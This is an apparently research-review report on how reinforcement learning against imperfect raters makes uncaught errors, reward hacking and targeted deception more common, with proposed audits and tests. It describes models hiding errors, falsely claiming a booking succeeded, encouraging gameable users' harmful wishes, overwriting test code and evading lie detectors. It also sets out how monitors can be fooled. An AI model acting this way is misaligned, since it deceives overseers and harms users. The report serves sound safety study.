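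Penalizing the errors a rater can see may sometimes reduce the ones it can't. If a model's empty-list bugs and large-integer bugs both come from careless handling of unusual inputs, penalizing the empty-list bugs could make the large-integer bugs rarer too. Filtering can't have this effect, because it only discards outputs. But penalizing caught errors can make uncaught errors more common if the caught errors have more in common with correct answers than with the uncaught ones.

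### The digit-replacement task

The researchers tested the same ideas on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, using the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which a checker reads only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt gave six digits and a table for replacing each with a pair, so a full answer had twelve digits. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, of which 30% solved the task, 30% copied the hint (whose first ten digits were wrong), and 40% got the last digit wrong. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO on 320 sampled responses, without a KL penalty.

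| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Uncaught errors | 39.1% | 97.2% |
| Uncaught share of accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Filtering never makes a correct answer less likely on any prompt, so filtering alone cannot explain the fall in correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%, even though these figures pool many prompts. All five training runs showed the same pattern.

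The result fits the growth condition but is a weak test of it, because uncaught errors outnumbered correct answers from the start. A second mixture of demonstrations also began this way, with 49.2% uncaught errors and 31.2% correct answers, and ended with 0.5% correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a language model that begins with few uncaught errors would lose them, as the bandit did.

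It also gives no evidence of strategic placement, since copying the hint works on every prompt and the model had learned to do it from demonstrations. GRPO compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing when they are all equal. By the end, the checker accepted nearly every answer, so training had almost no signal left to restore the correct ones.

### Why the training record can't reveal uncaught errors

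Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what a developer can learn about this from the training logs. They assume that the rater is fixed, gives pass-or-fail verdicts and never rejects a right answer.

The limit on detection mentioned earlier can be shown by imagining the same training run in two worlds. In one, every accepted output is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The rater and the random numbers are the same in both, so the model draws the same first output, the rater gives the same verdict, and the weights change in the same way. The same holds at every later step, so the logs are identical. A monitor that reads only the logs must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, and its chance of detecting uncaught errors equals its chance of raising a false alarm.

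Knowing that uncaught errors exist doesn't help a monitor find them. For any world with both correct answers and uncaught errors, there is another with identical logs in which every accepted output that was right is wrong, and every one that was wrong is right. A monitor that judges a particular accepted output therefore gives the same verdict in both worlds and is wrong in one of them. Even if it guesses at random, its error rates in the two worlds add up to one, so in at least one of them it errs at least half the time.

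The same swap defeats any automatic correction that uses only the logs. Suppose a correction lowers *u* without lowering *g*. In the swapped world, the same change to the weights lowers the probability of correct answers and preserves the errors. More data from the same rater doesn't help, because those data would also be identical in both worlds.

The KL penalty is one such correction. As the table above shows, at its optimum it returns the odds to their starting value, whether or not that helps. This protects the few correct answers from being crowded out when the model starts with mostly uncaught errors, but it undoes the improvement that gradient flow would have made when the model starts mostly correct.

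The penalty limits how much training can change the model, but the limit can be very loose. Moya and colleagues show that, if training starts from the reference model, the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − *a*)/β, where *a* is the initial acceptance rate and β is the penalty's weight. They also show that the rate of uncaught errors can't rise by more than the square root of half that divergence. With an initial acceptance rate of 80% and β = 0.43, this allows a rise of 48 percentage points.

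These results rule out a method that works for every possible division of accepted outputs into right and wrong, but a particular monitor may still succeed on a particular task. Someone who reads a program and knows what it should do has information that the rater's verdicts don't contain. The proofs apply to such a reader only if that knowledge still leaves both of the swapped worlds possible.

### Correcting training with audits

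Moya and colleagues get the missing information from *audits*, which check whether an accepted output is correct. Their correction estimates which change to the weights would make uncaught errors more common, and moves the weights the opposite way. Because outputs share weights, this can also suppress correct answers, so the researchers remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. If the rate of uncaught errors *u* falls while the acceptance rate *a* = *g* + *u* stays the same, the rate of accepted correct answers *g* must rise by the same amount.

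On the digit task, training with an audit of every accepted answer raised correctness from 30.5% to 97.2%. Training on the same number of samples without audits left 2.2% correct. Auditing each accepted answer with a probability of one quarter gave 95.2% and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing. Auditing half of the answers gave 93.9%, lower than auditing a quarter, so the differences in correctness among the three audit rates are probably noise.

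Removing the part of the correction that affects acceptance made less difference than the audits themselves. Without that part, the correction amounts roughly to giving less reward for errors that an audit finds. This simpler version reached 98.4% correctness with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the auditing, slightly better than the full method in both cases. The full method improved faster early on, reaching 85.0% correctness after five rounds, against 65.6% for the simpler version.

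The formal guarantee is narrower than these results. It requires the probabilities to change smoothly, the audits to cover every uncaught error the model produces during training, and the correction to stay strong enough throughout. Under these conditions, the uncaught share stays below a bound that decays exponentially to a floor. Stronger correction lowers the floor, and stronger pressure toward errors from the rater's reward raises it.

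Random partial auditing can work because every accepted answer has some chance of being audited. The researchers give an audited error more weight the less likely it was to be audited, so their estimate is right on average, though noisy when audits are rare. This argument doesn't cover errors that no audit could reach. In the bandits, where the researchers audited only a fixed subset of responses, uncaught errors stayed common when that subset was small.

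The argument also assumes accurate audits. If auditors, like the rater, never test programs on large integers, they will accept the same faulty programs, and the correction will leave those errors uncorrected. The experiment avoided this problem because a program could check all twelve digits. Most tasks have no such check, which is why they need an imperfect rater.

### When the rater pays more for the error

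So far, the rater has rewarded correct answers and uncaught errors equally. If a reward model scores an uncaught error higher than a correct answer, the error's odds relative to the correct answer rise under the exponential formula. They triple when the score gap is β × ln 3, or about 1.1β, which is 0.11 at β = 0.1.

In the worked example, tripling turns 10 uncaught errors for every 70 correct answers into 30 for every 70. If caught errors score low enough to disappear, the 70/20/10 split of correct answers, caught errors and uncaught errors becomes 70/0/30, the same result as full relocation in the report's first table. Here, though, the model makes the same uncaught errors as before, only more often, because they score higher. An auditor would see 20 points of caught errors replaced by 20 points of uncaught errors, with no change in correctness, and might well conclude, wrongly, that the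 model had moved its mistakes to where the rater couldn't see them.

A pass-or-fail rater can also reward answers unequally if it rejects some right ones. Suppose it always accepts a certain wrong answer but rejects the right one 11% of the time because of its formatting. The average rewards are then 1 and 0.89, and at β = 0.1 the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one triple, as before. False rejections are common in practice, so uncaught errors can become more likely relative to correct answers without looking better than them.

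*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a case that looks like targeting. Researchers used several weakened raters to train a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. One rater checked whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, so it passed the check trivially. The number of citations rose within the first third of training, while the explanations stayed a normal length. The paper concludes that the hack targets the quantity the rater can't see. A simpler account is that each extra citation makes the set more likely to be sufficient and so earns more reward on average.

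### Errors the policy can find and reproduce

The equations describe how uncaught errors grow once the model produces them, but they don't show how often this happens with real raters. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a rater errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the outputs the rater wrongly accepts.

Random errors do little damage because no type of output reliably triggers them. If a rater wrongly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, regardless of content, the average reward advantage of a right answer is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ and stays positive as long as that factor does. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a factor of 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared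 with 75.9% without noise. However, a different model collapsed at 30%, so the factor alone doesn't predict whether training will succeed.

Errors that follow a pattern are different because the policy can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise perfect checker of decimal sums. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, training without these errors reached 85.6% accuracy, while training with the "Certainly" rule leveled off at 64.3% and training with the "python" rule ended at 0.6%.

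The two words had different effects because of what else the model learned along with them. With "Certainly", the model added the word at the start and went on reasoning mostly correctly. The checker then accepted nearly everything, so training no longer pushed the model to improve. With "python", the model began to write code for the sum and then invent its output. Because the model's weights are shared, rewarding that one word also reinforced a way of answering that gets sums wrong.

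The rater's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse completely even when the rater initially accepts very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a checker whose errors were lopsided around the true answer caused a collapse, while a symmetric version that made strictly more mistakes caused only a plateau. Lopsided tolerance presumably rewards the model for shifting its answers to one side of the right answer, whereas under symmetric tolerance the right answer remains the safest one.

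The extra reward that came with the trigger, multiplied by how often the starting model already produced the trigger, predicted the damage better. The frequency matters because, as in the simplest case above, training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. Gupta and Joshi note that the policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger's advantage was too small.

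Whether the policy finds the error can also depend on luck. In one study, five of ten training runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, only two of eight models learned to cheat by overwriting the test code they could access. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge, policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. A developer who sees no growth in exploitation during a single short run can't assume that none will occur.

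Training does not lead a policy to some of the errors that a checker misses. Gupta and Joshi place the uncaught errors in Zhang's Python exercises in this group because they did not become more common with training. False rejections can also change a policy's behavior without rewarding any error. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, policies learned to answer in Chinese.

The evidence covers some models and tasks much better than others. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of agents on long tasks, even though audits show that the checkers for those tasks have many exploitable gaps. The planted patterns are also easier to learn than most real blind spots, since a single word triggers them on every question.

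### Training only on acceptable outputs

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) suggests that the problem is not only that raters accept wrong answers, because it can persist when a model is trained on outputs that contain no errors. The experiment used coding tasks on which a model can cheat by special-casing the tests instead of solving the task.

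The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that encouraged this kind of cheating, drew ten answers to each problem, and kept only the honest ones. After further filtering, 146 examples remained. They then fine-tuned models on these examples with the encouraging prompt removed, a procedure they call re-contextualization. Cheating became more common in GPT-4o but less common in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, re-contextualization led to more cheating than fine-tuning on honest answers with the prompt left in place.

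The filter checked the programs but not the reasoning that led to them. In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an author reports that half of the reasoning traces in the training set mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the models to think about the tests, which may also lead them to cheat more. One commenter describes this as reward reinforcing the computations that led to an output, as well as the output itself.

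Filtering never makes a rejected output more likely, but in this case one model cheated more after training, because the examples that passed the filter showed a related habit. Two differences from ordinary feedback training probably strengthened the effect. Fine-tuning on good examples never penalizes cheating directly, whereas a rater that detects it would. The examples also came from a model given a different prompt, so they contained far more discussion of tests than GPT-4o-mini would normally produce.

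Imperfect labels are another possible explanation, since the automatic judge missed two or three cheating programs, which were removed by hand. But missed cheating is an unlikely cause, because the effect first appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task that needed no judge. Hidden signals that only a model of the same kind can pick up don't fully explain the effect either, because the data also affected models other than the one that wrote it.

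Another commenter suggested fine-tuning on the final programs without the reasoning, and predicted that most of the increase would vanish. The author agreed the test would be valuable. If the prediction holds, a filter that also screened the reasoning might prevent much of the effect. A third commenter pointed out that gradients favor whatever change most easily makes an output more likely, which need not be a change that strengthens the reasoning that originally produced it.

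## What strategic placement requires

Gradient training can make uncaught errors more common even if the model takes no account of what its rater checks. For strategic placement, errors the rater can't see must also receive more reward than whatever the policy would otherwise do, and the policy must produce such errors during training so that they can be reinforced. The policy must also respond to some sign of what the rater can see.

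### When a hidden error pays

Under a pass-or-fail reward, an uncaught error never earns more than an accepted correct answer, so hiding an error increases the expected reward only when the policy can't reliably get the answer right. Suppose a genuine attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the rater catches a failed attempt with probability *k*. On average, a genuine attempt then earns 1 − (1 − *s*)*k*, and a wrong answer that the rater catches with a lower probability *k*′ earns 1 − *k*′. The wrong answer earns more whenever *k*′ is below (1 − *s*)*k*. The table assumes that the rater catches 90% of failed attempts.

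| Chance that a genuine attempt succeeds | Average reward of a genuine attempt | Checkability below which a hidden error earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 70% | 0.73 | 27% |
| 95% | 0.955 | 4.5% |

A model that succeeds only 30% of the time gains by switching to a wrong answer that the rater catches 60% of the time, while one that succeeds 95% of the time gains only if the rater almost always misses the error. Making a model more capable therefore weakens the incentive to place errors strategically on tasks it masters, but the incentive returns on harder tasks. It also returns on easy tasks if the rater scores some errors above correct answers.

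### Producing the error and detecting the blind spot

An error that the starting model makes once in 100,000 answers has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 10,000 training samples. But a well-hidden error can develop gradually. If vague wrong explanations pass slightly more often than precise wrong ones, training makes vague explanations common, and variants that hide the error better then have more chances to appear. To learn placement, the policy also needs samples from both places the rater checks and places it doesn't, so that careless work lowers reward only where the rater checks.

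Strategic placement requires a sign of low checkability, which can be anything in the prompt or conversation that tends to accompany it, such as a long source passage, a specialist subject or a remark about which tests will run. Without a sign, the policy can only adopt a fixed habit, such as always mishandling large integers. If the rater never tests large integers on any task, that habit earns as much reward as responding to a sign would, so training does not favor responding to signs.

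Untargeted growth doesn't involve this response to a sign. It still depends on sampling, but under the growth condition, uncaught errors can become more common relative to correct answers without earning a higher reward.

### Feedback from raters with a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the incentive mathematically. In its model, an agent passes through a series of states, such as the steps of installing software, and the rewards for those states add up to its true *return*. The rater sees only observations of the states, such as a log file. The rater then forms a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each series of states that could have produced the log. The rater's estimate of the return is the average of the possible returns, weighted by these probabilities. When comparing two logs, the rater usually prefers the one with the higher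 estimate, and does so more reliably as the gap widens.

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater sees everything. Lang and colleagues show that if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the rater's estimate of the return instead of the true return. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore the one that looks best to the rater.

They call the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true return the *overestimation error*, and the amount by which it falls short the *underestimation error*. One of the two is always zero for any series of states, so averaging over everything a policy does gives

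estimated performance − true performance = average overestimation − average underestimation.

Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its estimated performance are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true performance are both lower, meaning that it gives up some true performance to make its good work visible.

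Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF goes wrong in this setting, it produces deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Replacing the truly best policy with the best-looking one raises estimated performance and lowers true performance, which widens the gap between them. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation together with the higher estimate, and overjustification is a fall in underestimation together with the lower true performance.

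### A hidden installation error

One of their examples is an agent that installs software for a graphics card. The agent first installs the drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 to the reward, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. Users dislike this, so a hidden failure subtracts 1 more than a visible one.

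Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure, and considers the two equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the rater values that log at −2. A log that shows the failure is worth −4.

| After installing the drivers | True performance | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
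| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, although logging them is better for the user. The rater overestimates this policy by 1.5 on average, so it is a case of deceptive inflation. RLHF would favor logging only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

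Too much suspicion from the rater causes overjustification. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop, which is worth 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values the silent log at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, both actually and in the rater's estimate, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

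Lang and colleagues checked both cases by learning a reward from a simulated rater's choices and computing the best policy for it. The results matched the theory in all ten runs of each case. The researchers then gave the learning algorithm an exact model of what the rater sees and believes. When the installation had a 50% chance of success, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices can't reveal separate values for success with and without suppression. When the chance was 10%, the agent stopped, as it should, but the same ambiguity remained and the researchers attributed the good result to luck.

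This theory shows that there is an incentive to hide errors, but it compares only optimal policies, so it doesn't show that training would find the policy that looks best to the rater. The agent in the example also doesn't need any sign of what the rater can see, because the rater always reads the same log and hiding errors every time is enough.

Deceptive inflation is also a broader category than strategic placement. Under a pass-or-fail reward with no false rejections, estimated performance is the acceptance rate and average overestimation is the probability of an uncaught error. Lang and colleagues measure both quantities relative to the truly best policy. An auditor who measured them relative to the starting model instead would count pure filtering as deceptive inflation, because filtering raises both.

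### Clustering, following and representation

Claims that a model places its errors vary in strength. The weakest is that errors cluster where the rater cannot detect them. An auditor can establish this by checking outputs with a better method than the rater's, but selective removal alone can produce this clustering.

A stronger claim is that errors follow the blind spot when it moves, but the evidence for this depends on how the researchers move it. Suppose a starting model writes correct programs 80% of the time, programs that fail on empty lists 10% of the time, and programs that fail on large integers 10% of the time. If the rater tests only empty lists, filtering leaves 88.9% correct programs and 11.1% large-integer bugs. If the researchers go back to the starting model and use a rater that tests only large integers, filtering leaves 11.1% empty-list bugs. Filtering alone makes the errors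 appear to move into the new blind spot, without either policy adapting to its rater.

Continuing to train the same model under the new rater is a better test, because filtering can't bring back bugs it has already removed. But a KL penalty spoils this test too, since it pulls the policy back toward the starting model and its bugs. The cleanest method is to leave the trained weights alone and change only the cue about the rater, for example by stating in the prompt which tests the rater will run. If the errors shift, the policy is responding to that cue.

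The strongest claim is that the policy represents the blind spot, meaning that it holds information about what the rater can see and uses it to decide where to be careful. Such a policy should be able to respond to a description of a rater it did not encounter in training, whereas a learned reaction to one familiar cue would probably not carry over. A policy can represent the blind spot without knowing that a particular answer is wrong. For example, it might skip the work of handling large integers because raters rarely test them, without working out whether its program fails there.

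### A prover rewarded for misleading

Researchers have trained models to place errors on purpose. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wanted solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that people could check easily. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. They rewarded it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so. They then retrained the verifier on solutions from every round so far and repeated the process.

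In theory, this game ends with a verifier that has no blind spot for a prover to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier moves first and anticipates the prover's best reply, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, and real networks only approximate this result.

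Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. People checking solutions under time pressure became less accurate on the sneaky prover's work and more accurate on the helpful prover's. The training never used human judgments, so the sneaky prover can't have learned where people in particular fail to look. The researchers were surprised that what was hard for a small model to check was also hard for people. This supports only the claim that the errors cluster where people tend to miss them, presumably because small models and hurried people find similar mistakes hard to spot.

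The experiment created the incentive by always rewarding the sneaky prover less for a correct solution than for an incorrect one. Ordinary feedback training has no such rule. A comparison model that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers is more relevant to ordinary training. Its solutions also became hard for people to evaluate, although it gained nothing from being hard to check. Low checkability can therefore arise as a side effect of training, so finding errors in text that people struggle to check doesn't show that the model put them there because the text is hard to check.

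Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, changed the game so that the helpful prover no longer had to solve the problem. One model solved it, and a second model, the translator, rewrote the solution in a form that a verifier could check. The misleading version of the translator received the correct answer, so it did not have to work out which answer to avoid. It needed more training steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, which Kim and Lee interpret as a sign that the verifier had become more robust. They used small models, reported two rounds and ran no human tests, so the result provides little evidence about people.

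Kim and Lee reset the translator to the same base model before every round, so the misleading version carried nothing over from the previous round. Any change in its errors between rounds came from training it against a different verifier. In this setup, the errors follow the verifier's blind spot through retraining, and each resulting policy may be able to fool only the verifier it trained against.

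### Users whose approval rewards harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that did respond to a sign. The researchers studied the effects of training on users' approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, instead of paid raters' judgments. They simulated the users with language models and started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each iteration, they collected conversations, labeled them using the simulated feedback, and updated the model.

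In one set of conversations that closely resembles the hidden installation error, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to respond badly when the assistant mentioned the error. Over a few iterations, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

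The evidence for targeting comes from conversations in which users discuss personal problems as they might with a therapist. Williams and colleagues made some users *gameable*, meaning that, unlike the others, they approved when the assistant encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes and give everyone else appropriate advice.

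The trained model identified gameable users from background information that suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the assistant. It responded differently to two conversations that differed only in the user's character. The researchers report that targeting also emerged when the background didn't describe gameable users as gullible, so the model could pick up other cues that correlated with the reward.

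This case meets all the requirements for placement, although the fault is harmful advice and the "blind spot" is a user who approves of it. Harmful encouragement got more reward from gameable users than good advice did, the starting model produced some version of it often enough for training to reinforce, and the background information showed which users would reward it. The study doesn't show that the model would adapt if the users changed. If gameable users began to punish harmful encouragement, a model that had only learned to associate certain descriptions with approval would keep encouraging them until further training corrected it.

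Targeting also makes the behavior hard to find. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the starting model. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it, but it did improve the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

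The researchers also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, using GPT-4o-mini as a second judge. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from learning to claim false successes, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. Williams and colleagues see this as a shift to a subtler form of manipulation, but it could also be selective removal. The model already discouraged some users from booking when trained without the filter, so a filter that removed only the lies would leave discouragement as the main way to avoid a bad rating. The filtered model came from a separate training run, so the comparison doesn't show an existing policy changing its behavior in response to a new check.

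Paid raters are harder to target individually than users because a model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer. It can only use weaknesses that raters share. Williams and colleagues note an exception when raters hold conversations with the model, since what they write reveals something about them. Otherwise, any sign that an answer will be hard to check has to come from the task itself, such as the length of a document.

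### Selection without intent

Errors can come to match a checker's blind spot through selection alone, at least in one sense. Dark peppered moths became common in Britain when soot blackened the trees they rested on, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. The moths' coloring changed with what birds could see, without any moth knowing this.

Selection among trained models could work in the same way. Suppose developers keep a large population of policies and fill each new generation with the winners of ten-way contests judged by the rater. If one policy in 10,000 places its errors in the rater's blind spot and always beats those that don't, such policies make up about 0.1% of the second generation, 1% of the third, 9.5% of the fourth, 63% of the fifth and nearly 100% of the sixth. If the blind spot then moves and the population still contains policies suited to the new one, selection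 will favor them without any policy having to adjust.

Gradient training can build the adjustment into a single policy. When Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others, a model that treated everyone alike couldn't earn the highest reward, so training favored changes that made its behavior depend on the user. A simple association between a description of the user and a response is enough for this, without anything like a plan. With that association, a model with fixed weights makes errors in different places when the description changes.

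The objection is that an association of this kind covers only the signs included in training. To place errors in new blind spots, a policy would have to infer what the rater can see from the available information and choose its errors accordingly. That comes close to what people ordinarily mean by intent, even if the policy has no experience of intending anything. Selection could still produce such a policy. With only a few types of rater in training, a few associations may be easiest to learn, but with hundreds of different raters, a general method of working out what each one checks may be easier to learn than a separate rule for each.

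Selection can make a policy's errors follow the blind spots that training covers. The evidence from Williams and colleagues supports about that much, but it doesn't show a policy following a kind of blind spot it never encountered. This difference affects whether a remedy would work. Removing the user's background information from the prompt should stop a policy that relies on it from targeting blind spots, but a policy that works out the rater's limits for itself could use other information.

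A model's explanations can't settle whether it has intent. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, often while showing a willingness to manipulate, and rarely stated a harmful motive. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Researchers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. Lang and colleagues define deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and they note that other work also requires intent.

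### Training conditions that led to honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which training conditions produce honest models when simulated raters prefer a lie to the truth unless a lie detector flags it. They varied the detector's accuracy, the training algorithm and the strength of the KL penalty. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

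| Condition | Led to mostly honest models | Led to mostly deceptive models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lies the detector catches, training with GRPO | Above about 90% | Below about 70% |
| Training algorithm, with a moderately accurate detector | DPO, which learns from existing answers | GRPO, which learns from the model's own answers |
| KL penalty, training with GRPO and a detector that catches about 70% of lies | Strong | Weak |

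With GRPO, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. With DPO, the rate of lying rose gradually as the detector became less accurate, and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. The KL penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

These conditions closely match the requirements for placement. A more accurate detector reduces the reward for lying. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the model never gets to try its own answers and learn which ones earn the most reward. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model that is already fairly honest, and this protection depends on the reference model not lying often.

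Cundy and Gleave recommend combining these conditions and keeping a separate monitor out of training, so that developers can check whether the model has adapted to the detector. Research on penalizing models for their visible reasoning raises a similar concern, because the reasoning can change while the unwanted behavior continues. Cundy and Gleave's study used one dataset of about 65,000 examples and simulated raters that followed a fixed rule. They are unsure whether the results would hold for much larger models, which may learn from fewer undetected lies, or for current methods of training reasoning models, which use weaker KL penalties.

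## Comparing a trained model with its starting point

A developer who keeps a copy of the starting model can compare it with the trained model on the same prompts. This requires only the two models' outputs and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The comparison can show that training did more than remove caught errors, but it rarely distinguishes untargeted growth in errors from strategic placement, because both make uncaught errors more common.

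### Five tests on outputs

The simplest test is to sample many answers to each prompt from both the trained model and its starting point. If training only removed checkable errors, the share of answers with uncaught errors should be the same for both models on each prompt. If the trained model's share is clearly higher, training did something that selective removal can't do.

Best-of-*N* controls for how strongly training pushed the model toward acceptance. A developer increases *N* until the rater accepts the starting model's selected answers as often as the trained model's, then counts the wrong answers from each. Selection shifts both models' accepted answers toward hard prompts, so pooled figures are less misleading than in a plain before-and-after comparison. The method also works with graded scores, where selection alone can make a high-scoring error up to *N* times as common.

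A developer can also track uncaught errors through training. Under removal, the rate of uncaught errors on each prompt should stay flat, while growth and placement would both raise it. A sudden rise isn't a sign of placement, since a policy that happens to find a phrase the rater always approves would also produce one.

Random seeds determine which answers a model samples during training. If training only removes checkable errors, the result depends only on the starting model and the rater, so runs with the same acceptance rate should have about the same uncaught share. If an error has to turn up by chance before training can reinforce it, only some runs will sample it.

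The last test trains a second copy of the starting model under a stricter rater. Its result is easy to misread because stricter filtering alone can raise the percentage of programs with bugs that both raters miss. Suppose the starting model writes 60% correct programs, 10% with bugs that both raters catch, 20% with bugs that only the stricter rater catches, and 10% with bugs that both miss. After filtering with the lenient rater, 11% of the remaining programs have a bug that both raters miss. After filtering with the stricter one, 14% do. In both cases there is still one such program for every six correct ones. Only a change in that ratio would count as evidence of growth or placement.

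| Test | Selective removal | Untargeted growth | Strategic placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models on the same prompt | Same uncaught share | Higher after training | Higher after training |
| Best-of-*N* at the same acceptance rate | About as many wrong answers as the trained model | Fewer than the trained model | Fewer than the trained model |
| Uncaught share on a prompt during training | Flat | Rises | Rises |
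| Seeds with the same acceptance rate | Agree | May differ | May differ |
| Second copy under a stricter rater | Errors that both raters miss keep their odds | Odds may rise under either rater | Odds rise more under the stricter rater |

Only the stricter rater gives growth and placement different predictions, and even there shared weights could raise the odds without any response to checkability.

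### Labels the rater never had

Moya and colleagues proved that the training record can't separate correct answers from uncaught errors, so the labels that distinguish them have to come from somewhere else. Without those labels, sampling both models shows only that the trained one passes more often. Two seeds can have identical reward curves but very different shares of uncaught errors. A stricter rater can label the errors that it alone catches, but counting the errors that both raters miss requires a third check.

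Judgments of whether an answer is correct can come from an answer key not used in training, a larger test suite, or people with plenty of time, but all of these are sometimes wrong. Zhang labeled a program as wrongly rewarded if it passed a task's original tests and failed a larger suite. In a blind check by hand of 24 such programs, 8 of the verdicts depended on properties of the tests, and a second check overturned 6 of 20. In one exercise, which asks for the longest run of capital letters, a bug in the larger suite's reference solution makes the suite expect 0 for "Aaa" when the correct answer is 1. Zhang then classified all 2,821 programs with this label from the main model under written rules. As the rules improved, the proportion classified as definitely wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%.

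Estimates for single prompts also need many samples. Zhang's 16-program audit classified some tasks as clean, but programs written during training later revealed leaks in 74 of them. On these misclassified tasks, a median of 14 programs had passed the original tests, and all of those had also passed the larger suite. When 14 out of 14 programs are clean, the true share of passing programs with uncaught errors could still be as high as 23% at the usual 95% confidence level.

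Language models can sometimes do the labeling. Without running any code, GPT-5.6 rated a correct program above a wrongly rewarded one from Zhang's small models about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 90% of the time. When the wrong programs were ones DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself, it rated the correct program higher only 62% of the time, though the programs differed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. A strong model may therefore be able to audit a weak one but not a model as strong as itself.

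### Training against leaky tests

Zhang's experiment combined several of these tests. One group of runs, the leaky arm, rewarded programs for passing the original tests, about three per task. The other, the hardened arm, replaced these with about 105 machine-generated tests per task. The arms were otherwise identical, with 250 Python exercises, five random seeds, and 400 steps of GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct first and then repeated the design with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang used the larger test suite to score every model on 292 tasks held out from training.

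Zhang preregistered some of the analyses, fixing them in writing before the data existed, which prevents a researcher from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Zhang chose the exploratory analyses after seeing data, so their results deserve less weight.

| Finding | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the leaky tests on new tasks (Qwen) | 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74) | Preregistered |
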